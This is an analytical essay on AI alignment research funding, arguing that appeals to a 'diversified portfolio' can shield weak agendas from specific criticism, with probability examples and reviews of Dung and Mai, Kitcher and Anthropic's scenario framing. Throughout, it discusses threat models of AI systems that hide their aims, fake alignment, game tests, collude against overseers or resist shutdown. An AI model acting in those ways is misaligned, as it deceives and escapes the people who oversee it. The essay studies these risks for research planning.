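# How appeals to a diversified portfolio can shield weak AI alignment research from criticism

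## Alignment agendas, the people who fund them, and the dispute over portfolios

AI alignment is research that tries to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend, and to keep them doing so as they become more capable. Developers train a modern model, a large network, on data until its outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They can't tell from a good score what the network will do in situations the training didn't cover. In *Our priority research areas*, the UK AI Security Institute asks researchers to work on how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and how to design systems that don't attempt them.

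Nobody has a method that settles either question, so researchers pursue dozens of approaches at once. Funders often defend this spread with the portfolio argument, borrowed from investment, which says that an agenda deserves support because it is good to fund many different agendas under uncertainty. The argument is sometimes right, but people also use it when someone has raised a specific objection to one line of work. In those cases, it may only end the discussion without answering the objection.

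A research agenda is a line of alignment work with its own methods and goals. Interpretability researchers study the inside of a trained network to find out what it computes, hoping to find dangerous aims that its behaviour does not reveal. Researchers working on debate have AI systems argue against each other before a judge, on the theory that a true claim is easier to argue for convincingly than a false one. In training on human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind people rate highly.

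### How large the field is

The best recent count comes from Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the third in an annual series. Its compilers warn that they are not specialists in most of what they cover and that they spent about two hours on each entry. Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder in the field, paid for it.

Arb Research sorted alignment research from the year to 30 November 2025 into roughly 70 agendas and estimated that the field was growing by around 20 per cent a year. The boundaries are loose. A set of papers can count as an agenda because they share methods, aims, or just leaders and collaborators. The agendas range from tightly organised work on circuits (small functional parts of a network) at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to what the compilers call iterative alignment, the closest entry to training on human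 feedback. Iterative alignment has no leader, and most of its practitioners do not think of it as an agenda.

Staff numbers are even rougher. The Shallow Review's data table lists 100 to 200 full-time equivalents for the reverse engineering of networks, 50 to 100 for sparse coding, a technique that breaks a network's internal signals into separately interpretable features, and three for a mathematical programme called the learning-theoretic agenda. For iterative alignment, the Shallow Review estimates more than 500 people "in some sense", since most of the large developers have teams that do it. These figures can't be added up to get a headcount, because many rows are blank and the same people appear in several. In the same survey, Arb Research estimates that safety teams make up less than 5 per cent of staff at each of the five AI companies it compared, and less than 1 per cent at one of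 them.

For most agendas, the compilers also guessed how difficult a version of the alignment problem the work is meant to help with. In their worst case, AI systems commonly seek power, deceive without having been taught to, and pass hidden messages. Of the 74 agendas in the table, they assigned 18 to that worst case, 19 to a pessimistic case and 25 to an average one, and left 12 unclassified. Researchers are therefore working on different problems and using different methods, and "the field is diversified" could refer to either.

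### Who decides what gets money

The companies that build AI models employ their own alignment researchers and decide internally what those teams do, though executives may direct the work less than an outsider would expect. Arb Research quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying "I very rarely get to have anybody work on anything", because researchers follow their own interests. If that is accurate, the mix of agendas inside a company depends partly on whom it hires.

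Philanthropists are the main source of money outside the companies, and Coefficient Giving dominates among them. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. These sums cover technical AI safety, security and the training of new people, so spending on alignment itself is smaller, but the post gives no separate figure for it. A single grant of $160 million went to Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving.

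The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), compiled by the public grantmaking platform Manifund, lists Coefficient Giving alongside other philanthropic funders. Its figures for 2025 add up to about $566 million, with some double counting and a fair amount of guesswork. Coefficient Giving accounts for $409 million, or around 70 per cent. The dollar figure is higher than in its own announcement because Manifund counts two of its grant funds in full. A funder of that size can look across most philanthropically funded work and ask what is missing, while a small donor sees a few proposals at a time.

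Government funding follows a more formal procedure. The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications, from 466 institutions in 42 countries, for the first round of its Alignment Project. Staff judged each application on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capability, and shortlisted 101. These applicants then worked with the institute on their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. Sixty received funding from a £27 million fund.

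Reviewers of this kind are the fourth group with a say, and their influence varies widely between funders. At Coefficient Giving, a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator who proposes it, a change the funder made to speed up grantmaking. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money mainly from the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn, twelve part-time recommenders divided among three tracks advised on the 2026 grants, according to Manifund.

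These groups overlap. The UK AI Security Institute lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic among the Alignment Project's backers, alongside research councils and private foundations, and £5.6 million of the £27 million came from OpenAI. But nobody puts together the full set of agendas. Arb Research describes one part of its list, on the values and personas of models, as a "bottom-up set of things people happen to be doing", and the description would suit much of the rest. The existence of seventy agendas does not mean that anyone chose them to complement one another, as an investment manager would choose holdings. It is therefore fair to ask applicants who appeal to "the portfolio" whose portfolio they mean.

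### The "hard problem"

Critics of the current mix of alignment research often complain that it neglects the hard problem of alignment, meaning whatever difficulty would defeat alignment even if researchers had solved all the easier ones. They disagree about what that difficulty is. Some researchers believe there is one central obstacle on which everything else depends. Others see several separate difficulties, any of which could be fatal. Still others doubt that a hard problem exists and expect ordinary engineering to be enough.

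The view that there are several difficulties is the easiest to put into numbers. Shallow Review's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) lists thirteen, taken from a 2023 post by the researcher David Dalrymple (davidad), and counts the agendas that would help with each if they succeeded. It counts 29 for the danger that goals learned in training generalise wrongly to new situations, 26 for the danger that a superintelligent system fools its human supervisors, and six for the tendency of a goal-directed system to resist being switched off or modified. It counts none for the problem that any plan good enough to avert catastrophe may be too complex for people to check.

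Those counts are the compilers' own guesses, and they present their list as one view of the field among several. A researcher who rejects the list will not be troubled by the count of zero. Still, the compilers name the difficulties and say which agendas bear on each, and a claim about coverage has to do both before anyone can check it.

### A question about one proposal

A hypothetical grant application illustrates the dispute over portfolios. An applicant asks a funder for three years of support to improve the quality of human ratings of model answers, so that developers can train on cleaner feedback. A reviewer asks how this would help with a system that hides its aims. Such a system might work out that people are rating it and give them the answers they like while pursuing something else. The applicant replies that nobody knows which approach will work, that the field needs many bets,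 and that this is one of them.

Everything in that reply may be true, but it doesn't answer the reviewer's question. The reviewer asked what this proposal would do in a particular circumstance, and the reply was about the portfolio the proposal would join. The same reply would apply, word for word, to a proposal on debate, or to one on a method the reviewer has already rejected as hopeless. It therefore gives the reviewer no reason to fund this proposal rather than the hopeless one.

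According to Arb Research, iterative alignment, the largest agenda it lists by staff, assumes among other things that deception is hard for models without practice. This is Arb's reconstruction, and many people who do the work would put it differently. But if it is even roughly right, better ratings could achieve everything they are meant to without answering the reviewer's objection.

Judging a research proposal requires different evidence from judging a portfolio. To judge a proposal, a reviewer needs to know what the method does, what it assumes, and what happens if an assumption is wrong. To judge a portfolio, a funder needs to know how the proposals relate, and above all whether they would fail together. A favourable verdict on either does not justify a favourable verdict on the other. For example, twenty proposals could each pass expert review and all rely on the same mistaken assumption.

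The distinction also limits what critics can conclude. A reviewer who shows that cleaner ratings do nothing about hidden aims has not shown that the proposal should go unfunded, because it may deal well with some other difficulty. The applicant could have given a good reply by saying that the work would not help with a system that hides its aims, but would reduce the ordinary mistakes of systems that hide nothing, and that two other projects the funder supports are aimed at concealment. This reply also mentions the portfolio, but it includes a claim about what the project would add, which the reviewer can check.

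Some agendas are justified partly by what they add to a collection of methods. Activation engineering, for example, alters a model's internal signals while it runs to steer its output. Arb Research describes part of its purpose as adding "one more layer of defence to our bundle of partial alignment methods". A reviewer can challenge this rationale by asking which failures the extra layer would catch that the existing ones miss. The general claim that "the field needs many bets" gives a reviewer nothing similar to challenge, because it isn't about any particular agenda's contribution.

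A portfolio argument shields an agenda when someone offers it in place of an answer to a specific criticism of that agenda, whatever their intention. The applicant in the example may be sincere. An appeal to variety is appropriate when the subject is the whole collection of research. In the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, said that "we need independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches". She was explaining why her company supports a fund with many grantees, so her remark was appropriate, as it is when Anthropic describes its own safety research as a portfolio. If one of the 101 shortlisted applicants had said the same thing as Glaese to a reviewer who asked about hidden aims, it would have been shielding.

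The invented exchange between the reviewer and the applicant would have gone better with a written theory of impact and a written failure condition, neither of which requires them to agree about the hard problem. A theory of impact sets out the steps from a research result to lower risk, with the assumptions each step needs. A failure condition is a result or date, named in advance, at which the funder or the researchers would cut, change or stop an agenda.

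Theories of impact are fairly common, usually under the name "theory of change". The UK AI Security Institute had its shortlisted applicants refine theirs, and Arb Research gives one for most of the agendas it lists. These theories vary in how much they commit their proponents to. Arb's entry for sparse coding goes in a single step from breaking a model's internal signals into basic components to identifying deception and other misbehaviour. It leaves out what would have to be true for the components to reveal deception.

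Failure conditions are harder to find. The Shallow Review's table has columns for papers, staff, funders and target case, but none for the result that would count against an agenda. The review also has a "Graveyard" for inactive agendas, but they go there because people stopped working on them. A good idea can therefore end up there for lack of money, while a bad one may never do so if it stays funded.

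## When diversification helps and when it adds nothing

How much an extra research agenda adds to a portfolio depends on its chance of success and on how its success is related to that of the other agendas. The short calculations below show this with illustrative percentages, because nobody knows the real ones. In these examples, an agenda "works" if it produces a method that would on its own prevent a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

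The comparison with investment is only partly right, because diversification can do more for research than for an investor. An investor who splits her money between two shares with the same expected return keeps that return and lowers her risk of a large loss. In research, diversification can also raise the expected benefit, because people can adopt the best result and ignore the rest. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1987) therefore treats the social payoff from two research teams as the better of their two results, rather than the sum. On that assumption, a second team raises the chance of finding a solution, so parallel work on one problem is not necessarily wasteful.

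### Independent alternatives

Suppose that the agendas are independent, so that learning whether one works would tell you nothing about the others. If agenda i works with probability pᵢ, the chance that at least one works is

1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

If agendas succeed or fail independently, the chance that they all fail is the product of their individual chances of failing. Three agendas that each have a 10 per cent chance of success all fail with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, so the chance that at least one works is 27.1 per cent. The portfolio argument is strongest in cases like this, where no single agenda looks promising but the group has a much better chance.

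Suppose the portfolio also includes ten agendas that have no chance of working. Each multiplies the probability that every agenda fails by one, so the probability that at least one works stays at 27.1 per cent. The portfolio of thirteen is no more likely to succeed than the portfolio of three, though it looks much more diversified.

The ten are harmless only if they cost nothing. If a funder gives them half the budget, and the chance of each real agenda succeeding drops to 5 per cent as a result, the total chance of success falls to 14.3 per cent. Halving an agenda's money may not halve its chance, but even if each fell only to 8 per cent, the total would be 22.1 per cent, which is still lower than if the ten had received no money.

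An agenda can also make the others less likely to succeed, for instance by speeding up capabilities work, which leaves everyone less time. If it lowers each of the three chances from 10 to 9 per cent, the chance that at least one of them succeeds falls to 24.6 per cent. The harmful agenda would need about a 3.3 per cent chance of success to make up for that loss.

### Agendas that fail together

Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose instead that all three agendas depend on the same condition, say that a model's aims can be read from its internal signals. The condition holds with probability 0.3, and if it holds, each agenda independently has a one in three chance of working. Each agenda still has a 10 per cent chance overall, so a reviewer who assessed the three separately would notice no difference. But the chance that at least one works is now 0.3 × (1 − (2/3)³), or 21.1 per cent.

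The gap widens as the list grows. Arb Research counted about seventy agendas. If seventy agendas each had an independent 10 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works would be 99.9 per cent. If they all shared the condition, that chance could be no higher than 30 per cent. Anyone reassured by the number of agendas alone is assuming that they are close to independent.

A shared condition also affects which agendas are worth adding. A fourth agenda that depends on the same condition, again with a 10 per cent chance of success, adds 3.0 percentage points to the 21.1 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. An agenda with only a 5 per cent chance that does not depend on the condition adds 3.9. If researchers could instead raise the probability of the condition from 0.3 to 0.4, the original three agendas would reach 28.1 per cent.

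Correlation can also work in a portfolio's favour. Dasgupta and Maskin point out that basic research sometimes has only one right approach, which nobody can identify in advance, so the success of one project rules out the success of the rest. Three such agendas with a 10 per cent chance each give a 30 per cent chance that one succeeds, compared with about 27 per cent if they were independent. This is the best case for a broad portfolio, and it requires the agendas to rest on different assumptions about how the problem will turn out.

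### Alternatives and parts

In all these examples one success is enough. But many agendas supply only one part of something larger. A safety plan might need ways to detect hidden aims, remove them and confirm that they are gone. If researchers have an independent 50 per cent chance of producing each part, the plan has a 12.5 per cent chance of working (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). If nobody is working on confirmation, the chance is zero, however well the other two parts go.

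A plan that needs all its parts to succeed requires work on every part, unlike a set of alternatives, where one success is enough. A second, independent team on detection would raise the chance of solving that part from 50 to 75 per cent, and the whole plan's chance of success from 12.5 to 18.8 per cent. But if nobody works on confirmation, the plan has no chance of success, even with ten detection projects whose different methods may make them look well diversified.

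An applicant who appeals to the portfolio therefore needs to say whether the agenda is an alternative to other agendas or one part of a larger solution. If it is one part, the applicant also needs to say who is working on the other parts.

### The removal test

In all of these cases, the value of an agenda to the portfolio depends on what the portfolio would lose if that agenda were dropped. A reviewer can ask this about any agenda, and the table gives the answer for four groups of three agendas.

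| How the three agendas relate | Chance with all three | Chance with one removed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent alternatives, 10% each | 27.1% | 19.0% | 8.1 points |
| Alternatives that share a condition, 10% each | 21.1% | 16.7% | 4.4 points |
| Alternatives that always succeed or fail together, 10% each | 10.0% | 10.0% | none |
| Parts of one plan that needs all three, 50% each | 12.5% | 0% | 12.5 points |

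In the first three rows, every agenda has the same 10 per cent chance of success, but removing one lowers the portfolio's chance of success by anywhere from 0 to 8.1 percentage points. Removing an agenda with no chance of success does not change the portfolio's chance, and removing the harmful agenda from the earlier example raises it by 2.5 points.

The test also depends on where the money and people would otherwise go. If a funder drops the ten hopeless agendas and returns their budget to the three real ones, the total chance of success rises from 14.3 to 27.1 per cent. If the researchers on the ten would instead leave the field and their donors would give to something else, dropping them gains much less. Researchers can't always retrain for a neighbouring agenda, so the gain will often fall somewhere in between.

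An agenda passes the test if the portfolio would lack something without it, even if it doesn't solve the hard problem. Even the proposal for cleaner human ratings could pass, if it would catch mistakes that no other funded project would.

### How much current techniques overlap

Safeguards that fail together protect less than they appear to. Dung and Mai (2025) apply this point to alignment in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. They start from defence in depth, the practice of stacking several protections so that an accident happens only if all of them fail. A single technique that fails 1 per cent of the time leaves a 1 per cent risk. Ten techniques that each fail 10 per cent of the time leave a risk of one in ten billion if their failures are independent. If the ten always fail together, the risk is 10 per cent, ten times the risk with the single technique.

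To find out which case is closer to the truth, Dung and Mai compare seven techniques. Three adjust a model using ratings or examples: training on human feedback, training on feedback from an AI system that follows written rules, and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model in the hope that the model will outperform it. The fourth is debate. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into pieces for weaker AI systems, then trains a stronger system on the combined result. Representation engineering finds and adjusts the internal signals that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposal for a system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals.

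They check each technique against seven conditions in which it might fail:

- Developers are unwilling or unable to pay the "safety tax", meaning the extra cost or lost performance that a technique brings.
- AI capabilities become extreme, or jump suddenly.
- Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- AI systems collude with one another against the people overseeing them.
- Narrow training, for example on insecure computer code, makes a model behave badly in many unrelated areas.
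- Checking a piece of work turns out to be not much easier than doing it.
- Good behaviour learned in training generalises dangerously to new situations.

Dung and Mai judge each pairing by argument, using published results where they exist. For example, training on human feedback breaks down when AI systems become very capable, because people can no longer tell whether an answer is right. But collusion between AI systems doesn't threaten it, because the feedback comes only from people.

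They conclude that the three techniques based on ratings or examples share almost all of their failure modes. All three inherit the weaknesses of the standard way of building models and assume that checking a task is easier than doing it. They are also cheap, whereas Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid many of the same failures but may be too expensive for companies in a race to accept. Debate and representation engineering fall in between and complement each other well, since debate might expose a model that is pretending and representation engineering avoids most of debate's failure modes. All seven techniques except Scientist AI remain vulnerable to dangerous generalisation.

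Dung and Mai's advice to funders closely follows the removal test. A technique has extra value if its failures are unlike those of the others, and they say research should often favour it over one that fails less often but whose failures overlap more with the others'. In the earlier example, a 5 per cent agenda added more than a 10 per cent one for the same reason. The advice is awkward for the current field because Arb Research estimates that the agenda closest to training on human feedback already has the most staff.

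The evidence for this is thin, as Dung and Mai acknowledge. Their analysis is theoretical and exploratory, with no experiments or estimated correlations, so it would be a mistake to cite the paper as a measurement of how correlated alignment research is. Two techniques that are both vulnerable to deceptive models might still fail on different deceptive models, so a shared weakness is a reason to suspect that they fail together but doesn't show how often they would. Some of the individual judgements are also inconsistent. Dung and Mai mark iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion in their table, but write in the text that it may be prone to both. They also leave out monitoring and safety evaluations, which differ more from these seven techniques than many of the seven do from one another, so a fuller comparison might find less overlap. The paper does show that a reviewer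 can ask about overlap technique by technique and get answers specific enough to argue with.

### The case for breadth

The best argument for a broad portfolio is that nobody knows which dangers advanced AI systems will pose. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that future models won't conceal their aims and a 40 per cent chance that they will. The funder already supports one agenda, which has a 50 per cent chance of working if models conceal nothing and no chance otherwise. A second agenda of the same kind, independent of the first within that scenario, would add 15 percentage points to the overall chance of success. An agenda with a 50 per cent chance of working against concealment, and no chance otherwise, would add 20, even though concealment is less likely. If the funder instead thought the chances were 80 and 20 per cent, the second agenda of the same kind would add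 more. Uncertainty about the threat therefore favours covering the less likely scenario only when the funder is unsure enough, and that much uncertainty is reasonable in this field.

A method may also be worth developing before anyone needs it. It is unclear whether AI systems will come to resist being shut down, and Dung and Mai argue that if they do, it would help to already have a training method that makes this resistance less likely. This method may add nothing to safety this year, but if researchers dropped it now, they would have to start from scratch if they needed it later.

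Diminishing returns are another reason to diversify. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Kitcher (1990) imagined a community of chemists with two methods for finding the structure of a molecule. Everyone agrees that one method is better, so every chemist rationally chooses it. But only the other method could have worked, so the chemists still haven't found the structure.

Kitcher asked how a planner would divide N workers between the methods. In his simplest model, a method with n workers succeeds with probability p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is its chance of success with unlimited labour and k measures how quickly it responds to extra workers. Early workers add a lot and later ones add little. To keep the algebra short, he assumed that the two methods can't both succeed. The planner should then give the better method

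n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

workers, and should divide the community whenever ln p₁ − ln p₂ is less than kN. Take 100 workers, k = 0.05, and methods with prospects of 30 and 10 per cent. The best split is 61 workers on the better method and 39 on the worse one, which gives a 37.2 per cent chance of an answer. Putting everyone on the better method gives 29.8 per cent. With only ten workers, all ten should use the better method.

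This result depends on how a method's chance of success rises with the number of people working on it. Kitcher also considered methods that make little progress until they have a critical mass of workers. On the curve he used, a method with a tenth of the workers it could use has less than 3 per cent of the chance it would have with a full team. If ten independent agendas could each use 40 people, and each would then have a 10 per cent chance of success, spreading 100 people evenly over all ten would give about a 15 per cent chance that at least one works. Dividing the same people into two full teams and one half-sized team would give about 23 per cent. Dasgupta and Maskin likewise accept that their defence of parallel research fails if the gains from scale outweigh those from variety. A funder who gives small grants to every agenda may therefore leave each with too few people to make much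 progress.

Kitcher's historical example is more persuasive than his algebra. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move the continents, and most geologists dropped Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift. A few, notably Alexander du Toit, kept working on it. Kitcher thinks geology was better off for their persistence, even if the evidence of the time was against them. He thinks a community can reasonably want some members to pursue an idea that all of them consider inferior. A funder can accept that argument without believing that every unpopular idea will turn out to be right, as continental drift did.

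### Whether researchers spread out by themselves

No planner assigned alignment researchers to their agendas, so it matters whether ordinary incentives would spread them sensibly. Kitcher found that ambition can help: if whoever solves the problem wins a prize, and everyone using the winning method is equally likely to win it, some researchers will leave the crowded method for the neglected one. If each method's chance of success rises quickly as researchers join, a method three times as promising as the other ends up with about three-quarters of the researchers.

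Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, built on the idea to defend science's habit of giving all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first. He argued that this habit allocates effort especially well where any success after the first brings society little extra benefit. That condition fits approaches that are alternatives to each other, but not defence in depth, where a second working safeguard can matter a great deal. His argument therefore covers only part of alignment research.

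Dasgupta and Maskin reached a gloomier result. In their model, two rival teams choose projects along a line, and projects close together tend to succeed or fail together. If a team moves away from its rival, it becomes more likely that one will succeed where the other fails, which benefits society. But neither team counts its rival's success as a benefit, so both stay too close. They conclude that academics "work on projects which are far too similar". This conflicts with Kitcher's result less than it seems to, because he asked how many people would join each method and fixed the relation between the methods by assumption, whereas Dasgupta and Maskin let the teams choose how closely their projects would overlap.

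Later critics have questioned the optimistic models on other grounds. Rubin and Schneider argue in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* that credit spreads through social networks and often goes to well-connected people, which can make the division of labour less than optimal. Romero (2017) objects in *Novelty vs. Replicability* that rewarding only the first discovery discourages anyone from checking it. None of them studied alignment research, and philanthropic grants differ from scientific prizes. Still, their work gives little reason to assume that seventy agendas that developed without a plan are well diversified.

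### Small chances that nobody can measure

A low chance of success is not by itself a good objection to an agenda. Adding a fourth independent agenda with a 1 per cent chance to the original three raises the chance that at least one succeeds from 27.1 to 27.8 per cent. An agenda with a 10 per cent chance would add ten times as much, but if it cost twenty times as much, the 1 per cent agenda would add more per dollar. When the aim is to prevent a catastrophe, even 0.7 percentage points may be worth a lot of money.

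Under Kitcher's first formula, a worse method with prospects of only 1 per cent should still get 16 of the 100 workers, although assigning them there raises the total chance of success only from 29.8 to 30.1 per cent. If its prospects are below about 0.2 per cent, it should get none. A small chance can therefore justify some funding, but not if it is close enough to zero. High stakes don't help a funder choose between agendas, because they multiply the value of every small chance equally.

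Nobody can say with confidence whether an agenda's chance of success is 5 per cent, 1 per cent or practically nothing. Kitcher's chemists could check how often each method had worked on other molecules, but alignment researchers have no such record because nobody has yet built the systems that the more ambitious agendas are for. People who disagree about the hard problem will also disagree about what would count as success. Kitcher conceded that even for ordinary science, exact probabilities were an idealised stand-in for rough judgements that a method has too many or too few followers.

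Alignment research also can't easily meet his assumption that everyone can recognise a correct answer when a method delivers one. If models hide their aims, a method could seem to work for years, and its supporters would raise their estimate of its chances on evidence that doesn't show whether it works.

More arithmetic won't remove this uncertainty. If a reviewer can only put an agenda's chance of success between 0.1 and 5 per cent, then adding it to two independent agendas at 10 per cent raises the chance that at least one succeeds by between 0.08 and 4.05 percentage points, which is still a fiftyfold range. Questions about structure are easier to answer. A reviewer can often tell whether two agendas rely on the same assumption, or whether anyone is working on the other parts of a plan, without estimating any probabilities. An applicant who can describe a realistic case in which the new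 agenda would work and the existing ones would fail has given a reason to think it contributes more than zero.

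## How the appeal to a portfolio turns criticism aside

An applicant can also appeal to the portfolio without describing any such case, in at least four ways. The applicant can discuss the whole portfolio instead of the proposal, use uncertainty about the hard problem to excuse not addressing it, claim that other people are covering what the proposal leaves out, or call the work useful without saying what it leads to. Each argument has a legitimate version that uses much the same words, and a reviewer can usually tell the two apart by asking one more question.

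### Changing the subject to the whole collection

In the invented exchange about cleaner human ratings, the applicant answered a criticism of one agenda with a claim about all of them, that the field needs many bets. That reply would have been fair if the criticism had been about all of them. For example, if critics complain that a funder's grantees contradict one another, the funder has to discuss its grantees as a group.

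In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen gave a legitimate answer of this kind on behalf of Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy. They recalled that when the funder entered the field in 2015, there were few obvious ways to help. It gave grantees a lot of freedom and ended up supporting many who disagreed about what the risks were and how to reduce them. Berger and Oehlsen considered this "a feature of our approach, not a bug". One group they had funded found that language models could help people with little laboratory training to develop new pathogens. Another, at the think tank RAND, found that current models did not substantially raise the risk of a biological attack. A funder that supports both groups is less likely to hear only findings that confirm its existing beliefs.

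None of this defends either paper against criticism of its methods. If a reviewer found a flaw in one of the experiments, the researchers could not rebut it by saying that their funder values disagreement.

Some people in the field go further and argue that a portfolio of more than three or four scientifically sound approaches would cover almost all the complexity of human values, so it hardly matters which approaches they are. Criticism of any one approach would then lose most of its force once the portfolio was large enough. But three of those approaches could be the techniques that Dung and Mai judged to share almost all of their failure modes, in which case the second and third would add little protection.

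The removal test tells the two versions apart here: what would the portfolio lose without this agenda?

### Appealing to uncertainty about the hard problem

No one knows which problem in alignment is the hard one, so an applicant can fairly object when a reviewer rejects every proposal that ignores the one she has in mind. But a reviewer can still fault an agenda for missing a difficulty. A homeowner may not know whether her house is more likely to burn or to flood, but she knows that a smoke alarm won't help in a flood. Similarly, a reviewer can be unsure whether future models will hide their aims and still be confident that cleaner ratings would do little about it if they did.

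Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues in detail from this kind of uncertainty, under the heading "Taking a portfolio approach to AI safety". The company wrote that it is very difficult to predict how even near-future systems will behave, so it preferred to treat a wide range of scenarios as plausible. It divided these scenarios into three groups by how hard it is to make advanced AI safe.

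| Scenario | What is true in it | What Anthropic said it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing techniques, such as training on human feedback, are already largely enough | Speed up beneficial uses, reduce near-term harms, perhaps move towards helping policymakers |
| Intermediate | Catastrophe is possible, but enough scientific and engineering work can prevent it | Identify the risks, then find and spread safe ways to train powerful systems |
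| Pessimistic | Nobody can control a system that is broadly more capable than people | Gather evidence that safety techniques can't prevent catastrophe, and sound the alarm |

Anthropic matched research agendas to scenarios, which is much better than saying that the field needs many bets. It expected training methods based on written rules to help in the easier intermediate scenarios, and interpretability to be the best bet in the harder ones. It said that one of its top priorities was gathering information about which scenario we are in. It also wrote that it should always act as if we might be in the pessimistic scenario "unless we have sufficient evidence that we are not."

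But Anthropic did not say in the essay how likely it thought each scenario was, how much of its research went to each, or what evidence would be sufficient. Without a standard for sufficient evidence, an outsider can't tell when the company ought to change course. Anthropic did promise to change direction if other work looked more promising. It also planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a capability threshold only if they met safety standards. It later made that commitment and has since changed it. A capability threshold would still not show when to conclude that the safety techniques had failed.

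Such a standard would be hard to write. Anthropic warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. It also expected that in a pessimistic scenario, the failure of its safety techniques would be a key sign that the problem could not be solved. But if the most pessimistic scenarios look like optimistic ones, the techniques will appear to work there too, and that sign will come very late.

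An Anthropic employee informally filled some of the gaps in comments on the version of the essay that Anthropic staff posted to a forum. The employee declined to give an official distribution but thought that views within the company averaged out to roughly equal weight on all the possibilities, with little evidence either way. The employee added that a one-in-three chance of the pessimistic scenario would be "absolutely terrifying". According to the employee, a non-trivial part of the research addressed pessimistic scenarios, but the company was currently in some ways more invested in optimistic ones. This was because progress on those was easier and because researchers needed simple techniques before they could study how those techniques fail.

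Another commenter pointed out that the scenarios call for conflicting actions, since building ever larger models is fairly harmless if alignment is easy but very risky if it is nearly impossible. The commenter's charitable reading was that Anthropic gave the scenarios equal weight because it took every view seriously. The uncharitable reading was that this left enough "free parameters and wiggle room" to defend scaling against any argument. When someone objects that larger models are dangerous if alignment is hard, a defender of scaling can always reply that it may be easy. The commenter also noted that even in the pessimistic scenario, Anthropic concluded that it should scale so that it could sound the alarm.

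The commenter identified a real weakness in the argument but gave no example of Anthropic exploiting it. Assigning probabilities to the scenarios would largely remove the weakness, if the company stuck to them. If the pessimistic scenario had a one-third probability, any harm that frontier models would do in it would get a one-third weight in the overall assessment, however good the work looked in the other two scenarios. A defender could no longer dismiss that harm by talking about a different scenario.

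It also matters who decides that the evidence is sufficient. In *Anthropic*, a page of critical notes from April 2023, Matuschak complained that the company had not discussed how its actions would affect other laboratories, or the incentives of its founders, funders and employees, who would all face pressure to accelerate. The complaint about other laboratories is a little harsh, since Anthropic did acknowledge that safety research on frontier models could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. The complaint about incentives is harder to answer, because a company that sells AI models has a financial interest in finding that it is not in the pessimistic scenario. A standard fixed in advance would have limited that interest's influence.

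Some forum contributors also use uncertainty to argue for a lower standard of evidence. They reason that experiments on dangerous systems are dangerous and that every existing theory of alignment has serious flaws, so the field should let many schools of thought grow on little evidence. This is fairly persuasive for theoretical work, because a wrong theory on paper uses few resources and harms nobody. But the argument provides no way to end a school of thought once it has started. Proponents also concede that the field may lack the money or time for so many schools, and that the answer may come from deeper work within the existing ones.

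When an applicant appeals to uncertainty, a reviewer can ask under what circumstances the agenda would not help and how anyone would know if those circumstances held. An applicant who is honestly uncertain should be able to describe the unfavourable case as readily as the favourable one.

### Assuming that someone else covers the rest

An applicant may reasonably leave a difficulty to others, but the reply becomes an evasion when the applicant has not checked that anyone else is working on it. If every team assumes that another team is working on it, they can all give the same reassuring answer while nobody does the work. Arb Research found that no agenda would help with plans too complex for people to check. That finding rests on the compilers' guesses, but it is at least a warning that such gaps are possible.

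Anthropic did check for gaps, at least within its own portfolio. It wrote that its interpretability research gives priority to gaps left by its other work. For example, if its research on supervision and training produced models that behaved well even under very hard tests, that result would fit a very optimistic scenario. But it would also fit one of the most pessimistic, in which the model recognises the tests and behaves well to pass them. Anthropic wrote that telling these scenarios apart seemed "nearly impossible with other approaches, but merely very difficult with interpretability".

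A critic can evaluate a claim that specific. Anthropic also called interpretability "a big, risky bet", and if the bet failed, the other five research directions, as the essay describes them, would have little chance of revealing which of the two scenarios held, even though the answer mattered to all six.

The employee who commented on the forum post described a somewhat broader effort. Researchers could look for signs that a model tries to deceive before it is good at it, in small models or early in training. They could deliberately supervise a weak model less closely, see whether it becomes misaligned, and study how the result changes with the model's capability and the strength of supervision. They could also trace why a model generalises as it does. The employee called these preliminary attempts, but they are specific enough for a reviewer to ask whether each would work if interpretability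 didn't.

It is harder to check that other people are covering a problem when they work in a different organisation or profession. A technical researcher may see the job as helping developers make the best of whatever situation they are in, and leave it to policy specialists to keep that situation from becoming desperate. This division of labour is sensible if the policy specialists have the power to slow a developer down. If they are counting on the technical researchers to make slowing down unnecessary, each group is relying on the other to keep the situation from becoming desperate, and neither is able to.

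So the reviewer should ask who is covering the rest, and check with those people that they are, which takes an email or two. A team may have dropped the project, or may be working on a version of the problem that would not help the applicant.

### Calling the work useful without saying where it leads

An applicant can properly say that a project would make matters somewhat better without solving alignment. But calling the project "useful" can gradually come to mean more than that. Some people in the field complain that researchers shift between claiming that work on a technique will plausibly help with alignment and claiming that the technique could itself align very powerful systems. The first claim is easy to defend, so a researcher can fall back on it when a critic attacks the second, then return to the second once the criticism stops.

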